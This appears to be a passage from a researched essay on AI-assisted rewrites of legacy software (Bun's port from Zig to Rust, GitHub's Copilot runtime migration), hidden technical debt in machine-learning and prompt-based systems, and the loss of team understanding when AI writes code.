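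AI has made writing replacement code much faster. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because its language, Zig, required programmers to release memory by hand. The Rust compiler catches many mistakes in releasing memory. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to convert its 535,496 lines of Zig. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once, the conversion took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in this account.

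Sumner asked for a translation that stayed as close to the Zig as possible. He first spent about three hours with Claude developing a guide to expressing typical pieces of Zig in Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions rather than the code.

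GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting its Copilot coding agent's harness, the program that supplies an AI model with instructions, memory and tools. According to Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and the rewrite took about three and a half months, roughly three weeks of his own time and about $120,000 in AI use. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The engineer, Toub, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before coding agents.

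GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) mentions a bridge that let the old and new code work together. Sumner had rejected gradual replacement for Bun because it requires temporary code that somebody has to remember to delete.

Bun's full replacement avoided a disaster like TSB's partly because the team didn't release the new code to everyone as soon as it was finished. The team merged the Rust version into the main copy of the code on May 14, and anyone who wanted to could try it early. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to it in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The first stable release came on August 20, fourteen weeks after the merge.

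Critics took the long wait as a sign that the rewrite hadn't been finished in 11 days. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) notes that the $165,000 leaves out the cost of the testing machines and of the work that Anthropic's staff and Claude did afterward. Over 18 days in July, the number of undecided proposed changes from Bun's AI account rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Not all of this was repair work, because the release also added many features. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release passes 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. In October the company Trigger.dev began offering the new version to its customers (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*). The rewrite seems to have worked, but it took 11 days to pass the tests and longer to replace the product.

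### What the tests could and couldn't preserve

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. Sumner gives figures for three platforms, and the tests make more than a million checks on each. He merged the rewrite only after every test had passed, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any. In effect, the team already had the characterization tests that most owners of legacy code have to write before changing it.

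The tests still missed some faults. By July the team knew of 19 that the rewrite had introduced, and it has fixed them all. Several resembled the wholesaler's refunds, because code that looked the same in both languages did different things. In one case, a check in the Zig code also did necessary work, adding a file to a list. Rust leaves the matching kind of check out of the version that users get, so the file was added only in the developers' version.

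Another fault came from a placeholder that the port had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The placeholder also exposed an old counting error that the port had copied from the Zig code.

One test failed before the merge because the Rust version of Bun could read a file that was supposed to produce an error message. The file had 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version used less memory for each level than the old version did. The test's name shows that it was meant to check that Bun didn't crash, so nobody needed the error. With a less helpful name, someone would have had to work out whether the limit was a requirement or an accident, because the test result alone didn't show which it was.

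Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, makes a sharper objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asks why tests that missed bugs in the Zig version would be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. He has a point, because passing the tests shows only that the two versions agree on what the tests check. But Sumner didn't rely on the tests alone. The Rust compiler rules out many memory errors that tests might miss, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have switched off some of its protections. "Unreviewed" is also too strong. AI reviewers went over every line, and Sumner compared much of the code with the original himself, though no one person could read a million lines in 11 days.

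### Whether anyone understands the new program

Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because it has the same structure. This is a good reason for translating literally. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory of the program because the program had hardly changed. But a literal translation doesn't give a theory to anyone who didn't already have one, and it may not stay literal for long, because the team plans to rework the code into more natural Rust. AI is doing much of the work. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 changes from Bun's AI account in a month and 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

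GitHub's engineers had more chance to learn the new code because they reviewed it in stages. But InfoQ counts 128 pull requests, the bundles of changes that colleagues review, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. A better test of their understanding would be to give engineers at either company a new requirement and see whether they can say where it belongs in the program and why, but neither company has published such a test.

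### Can AI recover what people have forgotten?

Both rewrites began with people who knew the old program, so they don't show what AI can do when everyone who knew it has left. The optimistic argument is that AI makes losing those people matter much less. An agent can read the whole program and every old change and ticket, which no person has time to do. It can also write thousands of characterization tests with little effort. Engineer's Codex argues that a rewrite suits agents especially well because the existing program serves as the specification.

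Bun provides some evidence for this. The Zig code depended on programmers knowing when each piece of memory was no longer in use, and often only close attention prevented mistakes. Sumner had Claude trace how the program used every field in its data structures and propose how long each one had to last. Other copies of Claude reviewed the proposals, and Sumner read the resulting list. Claude had written down what the code only implied so that other agents could follow it, and the finished program was a demanding test of that document.

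But the reasons behind a business rule may not be in the code, as this knowledge was. Engineer's Codex concedes that agents miss an old system's hidden behavior. At the wholesaler, an agent could have found the nine-year-old note about Harlow in seconds, and a careful one would have warned against changing the rounding. But it couldn't have learned that Harlow's software rejects mismatched invoices unless somebody had written that down where it could look.

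*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticizes a Microsoft job advertisement that set the goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. It says that suggesting a few engineers with AI can modernize a system of several million lines in months is dangerously naive, and warns that board members may put off dealing with their old systems in the hope that such an engineer turns up. Bun has since shown that the speed is possible. But Gergely thinks that to repeat what Bun did, a company needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and money to spend without knowing how well it will work. A government agency with a fifty-year-old COBOL program may have neither the engineer nor the tests.

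An agency could start by testing how well an AI agent explains the parts of an old system that its experts still remember, which it can do only while it still has those experts. It could pick twenty unusual rules whose reasons the experts know, ask the agent to explain them from the code and records, and have the experts grade the answers. If the agent invents convincing reasons for some of them, the agency will know not to trust its explanations of the rules that nobody remembers.

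## Tracking what a machine-learning system depends on

The engineer at the wholesaler could read the line of code that dropped the fractions of a cent, but a system that uses machine learning often has no such line. Suppose an online shop wants to block fraudulent card payments. It gives a training program several million past payments, each marked as fraudulent or not, and the program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's scores fit those outcomes as well as possible. An engineer can read all of the shop's code and still not know which payments the shop will block, because that depends on the training data.

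Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems have all the usual maintenance problems of software plus several of their own. The extra problems are hard to spot in the code because they come from how data moves through the whole system. The paper draws on experience rather than measurement and predates today's language models, but engineers and researchers still use its names for these problems.

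### How the debts build up

The shop in this invented example handles 100,000 card payments a day. Its fraud detector scores each one from 0 to 1, using forty inputs such as the amount, the time of day and the number of days since the customer last changed their delivery address. The shop blocks every payment that scores above 0.8.

These inputs are entangled, because how much the model relies on one depends on all the others. If the fraud team adds the customer's phone type and retrains the model, the model may rely less on the time of day, and scores will change even for payments where the phone makes no difference. The same can happen if the team changes a training setting or the training data. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An engineer who changes ordinary code can often show that the rest of the program behaves as before, but a retrained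 model may give almost every payment a slightly different score.

A shop's fraud detector works badly for gift cards, which the shop has just begun to sell. Retraining it would take weeks, so another team trains a small second model to correct the detector's scores for gift cards. If the fraud team later fixes the detector's mistakes, the second model will keep compensating for them, and decisions about gift cards will get worse. If teams stack several such corrections, they can reach a point where improving any one model harms the whole system.

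Meanwhile, the warehouse team finds the scores in a log file and, without telling the fraud team, stops asking for a signature on parcels whose payments scored below 0.1. The warehouse team is now an undeclared consumer of the scores. If a retrained detector gives lower scores overall, the warehouse team will leave more parcels on doorsteps without a signature. The fraud team could prevent this by restricting access to the scores, so that other teams have to ask for them.

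Some of the detector's inputs are hardly useful. It still receives the customer numbers that the shop replaced two years ago and relies on them for some long-standing customers, although a model trained without them would do just as well. When someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, those customers' scores will change. The team can find such inputs by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether accuracy falls. Other inputs are useful but unstable, because the teams that supply them can change them at any time.

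The detector also affects the data available to train later versions, because the shop never finds out whether a blocked payment was legitimate. Each new version is therefore trained mostly on payments that earlier versions let through. The shop could weaken this feedback loop by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through, though this would allow some fraud.

Most of the system is code and configuration surrounding the model. Sculley and colleagues say that a mature system might be at least 95% glue code, which gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. The system also has long configuration files, with entries such as an instruction to ignore three days in September when the shop logged an input wrongly. Engineers may not test these files, even though one of them contains the 0.8 cutoff, which may block a different share of payments after the model is retrained.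 Code left over from abandoned experiments is also a danger, and apparently caused the trading firm Knight Capital to lose $465 million in 45 minutes.

### A change that causes no error message

The shop's accounts team keeps the table of address changes. To reduce the load on its database, the team starts copying the table to other teams once a night instead of updating their copies continuously. It warns all the teams it knows are using the table, but it doesn't know that the fraud team uses it too.

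Until then, the detector had been good at catching thieves who get into a customer's account, change the delivery address and order something within the hour. Now the new address doesn't show up in the detector's data until the next morning. If the customer last moved 400 days ago, the detector still receives the number 400. That value is neither missing nor out of range, so no program reports an error.

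The shop gets 200 fraudulent payments a day, and 60 of them follow an address change on the same day. The detector used to block 54 of those 60 and now blocks 18. It still blocks 96 of the other 140, so its total has fallen from 150 to 114, or from 75% of the fraud to 57%. It also blocks 340 honest payments a day instead of 350, so complaints go down slightly. Customers take about a month to dispute a payment they didn't make. By then, the shop has let through an extra 1,080 fraudulent payments.

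The fraud team has no new release to roll back. Retraining doesn't help, because the training data comes from the shop's historical records, where every address change has its correct date. For the same reason, the detector still catches 75% of the fraud in tests on past payments, so the team may well conclude that thieves have changed their methods. Engineers call this kind of mismatch between training data and live data "training/serving skew".

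Comparing the live inputs with the training data would have shown the problem on the first day. About one payment in a hundred in the training data comes from a customer who changed their address that day, but the live data suddenly contains no such payments.

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 involved a fault like this. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and a database query regularly produces the model's list of inputs. Prince explains that after the change in permissions, the query returned duplicates, which pushed the list from its usual 60 or so inputs past a limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software failed with error messages. The older software showed no errors but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

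### Scoring the detector

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, turned Google's experience with such faults into 28 tests, in four groups of seven. A team gets half a point for doing a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point if a program runs it regularly. The fraud team might score as follows:

| Group | Two of the seven tests | What the fraud team does | Points |
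|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Every input is useful; the code that computes inputs has tests | Three tests automatically, one by hand | 3.5 |
| Model | Colleagues review the model's specification; quality is good enough for each important group of users | Two automatically, two by hand | 3 |
| Infrastructure | A new model goes to a small share of traffic first; the team can quickly return to the old one | Four automatically, one by hand | 4.5 |
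| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and live use; prediction quality hasn't fallen | Speed automatically, missed fraud by hand once a month | 1.5 |

The total is the lowest group's score, so the detector gets 1.5. Breck and colleagues describe a score between 1 and 2 as a first pass at the basics that may need more investment. The four groups average 3.1, which would fall in the band they consider appropriate for mission-critical systems. They use the lowest score because they consider all four groups important. Careful testing before release wouldn't have helped the shop, because the fault arose afterward. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can do good work in a stronger group without raising the total.

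The team could automate two more monitoring tests, one that reports changes in the data the system depends on and one that compares training inputs with live ones. Either might have caught the address problem. The monitoring score would rise to 3.5, and the total would rise to 3, the score of the model group, because the total is the lowest group score. But the team would gain the same two points by tracking the model's age and watching for invalid numbers, and neither test would have caught the problem. Every test counts equally because teams have different priorities, so a team can raise its score without dealing with its largest risk.

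Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was in use at more than 80% of them. Comparing training inputs with live ones was among the least used tests, although mismatches between the two had caused production problems for many teams. Several teams assumed that the larger team supplying their data would notice any fault in it. Others left monitoring to the larger system that used their predictions. One team discovered that a thousand-line file of untested code created its inputs.

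The score bands broadly matched people's impressions of Google's own systems. Counting failures at each score would be better evidence that the scores are meaningful, but the interviews suggest that the checklist is useful even without that evidence, because it led teams to notice gaps.

### What engineers watch

More recent interviews suggest that teams still have trouble tracing a bad decision to its source. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organizations, including banks and online retailers. In six discussions, people said they tracked summaries of the model's predictions, and in five they said they tracked its inputs. Only two groups measured the source tables, where the shop's problem began, and only two had a map of how data moved between steps.

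When the figures change, engineers often can't tell whether the change matters. A shift in the inputs could come from a failed job, a sales campaign or a lasting change in customers' behavior, and a larger shift isn't necessarily more serious. They then compare error reports from different systems by hand and call the teams that supply the data. Some also said that their systems' actions hid the outcomes they needed to judge the model, as happens with the shop's blocked payments.

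More alerts can make this worse. If the fraud team checks each of its forty inputs daily, and each check gives a false alarm one day in a hundred, the team will get a false alarm every two and a half days on average. Checking the same inputs separately for ten countries would produce about four a day. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who described this kind of alert fatigue. The engineers relied on staged releases, people on call and hand-written rules that stop incorrect outputs.

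To compare live and training inputs, a team also has to keep a sample of real payments, which privacy rules may limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of studies of such systems, lists collecting and storing this evidence lawfully among the challenges. None of these studies shows how often silent faults happen, and teams' own counts leave out any faults they miss.

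### Prompts, retrieval and agents

Many companies now rent a language model from a supplier instead of training their own, and control it with a prompt, a set of written instructions. Suppose the shop builds an assistant for disputed payments. It reads the customer's complaint, retrieves the relevant pages of the refund policy, can issue refunds through a tool, and keeps notes on past cases. The shop has no training data to maintain for this assistant, but the assistant's behavior depends on the supplier's model, the prompt, the policy pages, the refund tool and the notes.

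Most of the older debts have a counterpart here. A policy page is an unstable input, because editing it can change the assistant's answers even when nobody has touched the code, the prompt or the model. A mistaken note can affect later cases, which may produce more mistaken notes.

*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) compares correction layers with what it calls prompt cascades. A team adds an instruction to be polite, another not to promise refunds and another about the format, until nobody can safely edit the prompt. The paper recommends moving some rules out of the prompt. The shop could set a maximum refund in the code of the refund tool, where an engineer can test the limit and the code always enforces it. The paper also describes an insurer that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another. Each agent added a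 delay, and a change to one could require rechecking the whole chain.

In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) identify a counterpart in agent systems for each of 31 known types of technical debt. They derived these counterparts from theory and earlier studies rather than by measuring agent systems, so the list is most useful as a guide to where to look for debt.

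Some measurements come from code comments in which programmers admit to taking a shortcut. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, sorted 998 such comments from programs that use language models. Causes specific to language models accounted for 18% of them, and prompts, the largest of these causes, for 6.6%. In one comment, the programmer had yet to work out how to switch to a model that cost a tenth as much. The data dates from January 2024, before agents were common.

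Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 language-model projects with equal numbers of older machine-learning projects and ordinary ones. A detection program classed 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects as admissions of technical debt, against 4.10% in the machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the ordinary ones. But when researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from the language-model projects, 44% were false alarms, so the small differences don't mean much.

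Many of the comments described familiar problems, such as missing features and messy code, but others described new ones, including workarounds for faults in suppliers' software and code that had to wait for someone else's update. The paper gives the share of new types as 15% in one place and 22% in another. Programmers can only admit to technical debt they know about, so neither study would find an undeclared consumer or an input that has changed unnoticed.

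### Suppliers' models and unexplained instructions

A supplier's model can change, and the customer can't inspect or repair it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such changes. They chose 60 plausible requirements, such as warning travelers about the weather, for three tasks and wrote prompts that each included only some of them. They compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3.

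The models often met requirements that nobody had written down, but an update could change that. In 22.9% of cases, an update made the model worse at meeting a requirement. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unwritten requirements as for written ones. Moving from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A team that had never asked for skimmable answers would have had no reason to test for them.

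Listing every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the list grew. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but customers still have to find out which unspecified model behaviors they rely on.

The other new problem is a prompt full of instructions that nobody can justify. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, across 1,867 public projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason.

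Programmers can add an instruction in seconds, but they can't easily tell whether one is safe to remove. Taking out each instruction in turn to see whether anything goes wrong can mislead them, because two instructions may prevent the same mistake, and each looks unnecessary as long as the other is there. Ruling this out completely would mean testing every combination, which is about 550 billion for 39 instructions.

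Most instructions disappeared when someone cut at least three quarters of the file at once, after which the file started growing again. Outside these purges, people became less likely to delete an instruction as it got older, and they deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Chakrabarti concludes that people forget the reasons for instructions, which is the loss Naur described, though these files may be only a few months old. A statistical model based on the alternative explanation, that older instructions survived because they were good, fit the data worse.

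### Which records to keep

An organization can record some of these dependencies, though each kind of record goes out of date in its own way:

| Record | What people can find out from it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage, a map of where data comes from and which programs use it | Which models a change to this table could affect | Someone uses data by a route the map doesn't cover, as the warehouse did |
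| Model registry, a list of model versions with their training data and settings | Which model made a decision, and which earlier one the team can return to | Someone installs a model by hand, or a supplier changes a model without changing its name |
| Model documentation, such as a model card | What the model is for and where it works badly | The team retrains the model and leaves the text as it was |
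| Versioned prompts with reasons | Who added an instruction, when and why | A new model no longer makes the mistake that the instruction was for |

With data lineage, the accounts team could have found the fraud detector before changing the address table. A registry would have shown the fraud team that its model had not changed, suggesting that the problem was in the data. The model documentation would have helped little, because the model was still suitable for its purpose. Leest and colleagues heard about a model card in only one of their seven discussions.

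Lineage records and registries are easier to keep current if software fills them in. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that lets engineers label each input and automatically checks that every input has a label. For language models, Hydari and colleagues recommend a registry of agents, prompts and tools, and a single gateway for all requests to suppliers' models. The gateway could log the name of the model that answered, but it can't detect a change the supplier makes under the same name. To detect such a change, the shop would have to run a fixed set of disputes through the assistant regularly and compare the results.

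Programmers can use version control to record every change to a prompt, as they do for code. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends specialized tools for this, because prompts change along with the code, the model and users' feedback. But the history may not include the reasons for the changes. Several developers interviewed for *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) wanted to know why someone had changed a prompt. One relied on memory and another kept a spreadsheet.

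Chakrabarti tested whether writing the reason next to an instruction helps. He hid the instructions for a set of writing tasks, such as using exactly four paragraphs, and had AI models rebuild them from reports of what had gone wrong. Some of the models could leave comments for whoever edited the prompt next, which the model doing the writing never saw. After 51 rounds, the prompts with comments had 1.4% more instructions than the originals, and those without had 211% more. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the original instructions. The comments kept the prompts short but did not help the models recover more of the requirements.

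In a small test on files from 11 real projects, a model removed 17% of the instructions when it could read reconstructed reasons for them, and 6% when it could not. The shortened files also worked better, meeting 44% of the requirements instead of 38%. Chakrabarti still advises having a person approve deletions and excluding instructions that matter for safety from automatic pruning, because a model may remove an instruction whose reason still holds.

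## Keeping an understanding of code that AI writes

The programmers in Chakrabarti's study once knew why they had written their instructions, but later forgot. When an AI agent writes code, perhaps no one has ever known how it works.

Programmers used to learn how a program worked by writing it. To get even messy code working, they had to decide what each part should do and find out why their first attempts failed, which left them with a mental model of the program. Someone who asks an AI agent to write the same code can skip most of that work.

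Agents can also produce code faster than anyone can read it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies. One hadn't written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up on reading them. A third worked at an organization where AI had been generating about four million lines of code a year and was on course for fifteen million a month.

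### Three kinds of debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team building a software product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

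Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people and grows when a team loses its shared understanding of the system faster than it rebuilds it. Intent debt is in the team's records when they lack the goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents need to change the system safely.

Suppose an agent writes the code that a ticket shop uses to hold a seat for 12 minutes while the customer pays. The code has technical debt because the number 12 appears in five files, and anyone who changes it has to find all five. The team has cognitive debt because nobody on it knows that a separate program releases expired holds. If that program stops, they won't know why a half-empty hall appears to be sold out. There is also intent debt, because a manager chose 12 minutes after learning that some banks take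 up to ten to approve a payment, but didn't write this down. An engineer or an agent trying to speed up sales might now cut the hold to five minutes, and some customers would pay for seats the shop had already sold to someone else.

AI may reduce the first debt while adding to the other two. An agent can easily put the number 12 in one place and write tests for it, but the team won't learn about the banks from that.

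Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define cognitive debt relative to the work a person or team has to do, now or later. By this definition, a team can know very little about a prototype it will throw away next week and have no cognitive debt, though the same ignorance about a payment system could be very expensive.

Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for a decline in a person's own skills, which is a different problem from not understanding a system. An excellent programmer who joined the ticket shop yesterday doesn't understand its system. A colleague who has worked on it for years may understand it well but have become slow at writing code without AI. Programming without AI now and then might help the colleague, but it wouldn't teach the newcomer how the shop releases seats.

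### What experiments have measured

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code that AI helped them write. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with help from an AI chat. For a third piece, they only read a description of what the code should do. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn a percentage into a grade and calculate an invoice, and the researchers varied which task each participant did in which way.

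The participants didn't know that their understanding would be tested. Once their code worked, the experimenter planted four faults in each piece, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. The experimenter also gave them a ready-made solution to the third task, with five faults in it. The participants then had to find the faults without running the code or using AI.

| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
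|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

Participants finished about 20% faster and found 11% more of the faults with code they had written themselves than with AI-assisted code. They still understood the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, so they had learned something from writing prompts and fitting the answers together.

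Using the AI was worthwhile in this experiment. It saved ten minutes of writing, but added half a minute of searching and roughly one extra missed fault for every three people. After allowing for people's experience and other factors, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants needed 22% less time per fault in their own code, though the plausible range is about 1% to 38%.

Participants' advantage in finding faults in their own code came partly from memory. They said they recognized 59% of the faults they found in that code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They took the test in the same session, so the gap might be different after six months, when they would have forgotten much of both sets of code.

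The AI users didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people tested the two kinds of code, and ten participants admitted to checking the AI's work only superficially. One called it "a problem for my future self". People who kept more of the AI's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find the faults. This could be because they had thought less about the code, or because people who struggle with code rely more on AI.

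The tasks were tiny, and the AI was Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. When given only the description of the grading task, it got the code wrong on the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants had to work on the solution themselves. A current agent could do all three tasks without anyone looking at the code, which might leave people understanding less. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could also improve understanding, because its code may be closer to what people expect.

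They also summarize four related experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterward, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, some with a coding agent and others with a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

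Two smaller studies found little or no overall difference. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing program with GitHub's Copilot assistant. Copilot helped them do the tasks better but not understand the program better, although those who checked the AI's work often understood the program more. Alakmeh and colleagues compared people with and without AI and found no major difference among 21 participants. But those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to new tasks. Studies this small could easily miss an effect as modest as the one Oertel and colleagues found. Together, the experiments suggest that how much of the thinking people hand over to AI matters more than whether they use it.

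All five experiments tested individuals, mostly on small programs or short tasks, so they don't show what happens to a team over a year. Storey, however, is worried about what whole teams gradually stop knowing.

### What companies report

Evidence from companies covers longer periods, but it measures understanding less directly. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. By August 2026, the agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. The study estimates that someone in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents wrote in a week, which is more than the 168 hours a week contains.

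*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the assumptions behind that figure. A token, the unit of text that a model produces, counts as three quarters of a word, and people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, a person would read about 6.4 million words in 424 hours. Much of the agents' output is probably progress messages and abandoned attempts that nobody needs to read, but few people can follow unfamiliar code at 250 words a minute. Reading all of the output is impossible, though the estimate doesn't show how much of the deployed code went unread.

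Anthropic's engineers have responded by managing the flow of work. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, managing agents has grown from 10% to 22% of employees' work. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency, and one agent reviewing another's work.

According to the Korean summary, the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters produced much more code, and the extra code doesn't seem to have been worse, since people later deleted or reverted agent-written code as often as human-written code. The engineers chose when to start using agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

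This comparison is evidence against the idea that AI-written code soon stops working. It is much weaker evidence about whether teams understand the code, because a team reverts a change when it notices a problem and can tell which change caused it. The ticket shop's unexplained 12 minutes would cause no problem until someone changed them. If the share of reverted changes stays the same while the total number of changes doubles, the team also has twice as many bad changes to find.

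Surveys suggest that people accept code they don't understand. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 at work. In the survey, 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterward. These figures show that almost all of these developers had done this at least once, but they don't measure how often it happens. Before AI, most programmers had probably also copied a fix from a website without understanding it.

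The evidence about the consequences is mainly anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 pieces of writing, mostly articles by working engineers. The engineers described code that nobody could explain, reviews that had become shallower, and colleagues who avoided parts of the system they no longer trusted. One wrote that a ten-minute fix turns into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. People who have had trouble are more likely to write about it, and several of the articles came from companies with something to sell. The review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how common these problems are.

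### When the AI is the first to be asked

Engineers who didn't understand a piece of code used to ask a colleague. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees had begun taking their questions to Claude first, and 42% used it every day to understand existing code. One employee asked far more questions than before and took 80% to 90% of them to Claude.

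Developers who ask an AI instead of a colleague get an answer immediately, without interrupting a busy expert. One senior engineer was sad to hear from junior colleagues less often but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster.

But colleagues also learn from being asked. If five people ask an expert about the same program, the expert learns that it is confusing and the five learn who knows about it. If they all ask an AI in private, neither happens. Storey lists losing track of who knows what as a sign of cognitive debt. The AI may not retain anything from the conversation either, unless someone saves the answer where the next person or agent will look.

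Engineers also lose what they would have learned while looking for an answer. One Anthropic employee said that when people debug a hard problem themselves, they read documents and code that don't help solve it but teach them how the system works. With Claude, they go straight to the problem. But about half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings in 2026 than a year earlier. People may still be sharing plans and goals while talking less about how the code works.

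Companies may also have fewer newcomers to teach. Since early 2025, junior people have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the 2026 study. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The company tripled in size in a year, so it probably still employs more junior engineers than before.

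Wilmers and colleagues found that managers now look more for judgment and the ability to work independently, and less for technical expertise. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. A single company can avoid this by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that stops working if no company trains beginners.

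It isn't clear how far this has spread. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, because it appeared shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. In March 2026, two Anthropic economists found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 into the jobs most exposed to AI, according to TechInformed. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in those jobs, and an update that Fortune (2026) reported in July also found none.

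### Whether people still need to know

Some engineers think this kind of knowledge is no longer worth keeping. One engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues compared AI to compilers. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked the machine code they produced, but most eventually stopped. An Anthropic engineer admitted to losing programming skills but no longer needed them, and expected them to come back if that changed.

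There are good arguments for this view. Organizations have always relied on partial understanding, and managers depend on code they have never read. An agent can read far more of a program in an hour than a person can. If it can also explain and repair any part on request, people no longer need to know that part to do the team's work. Not knowing it is then not a debt by the definition Tavantzis and colleagues use.

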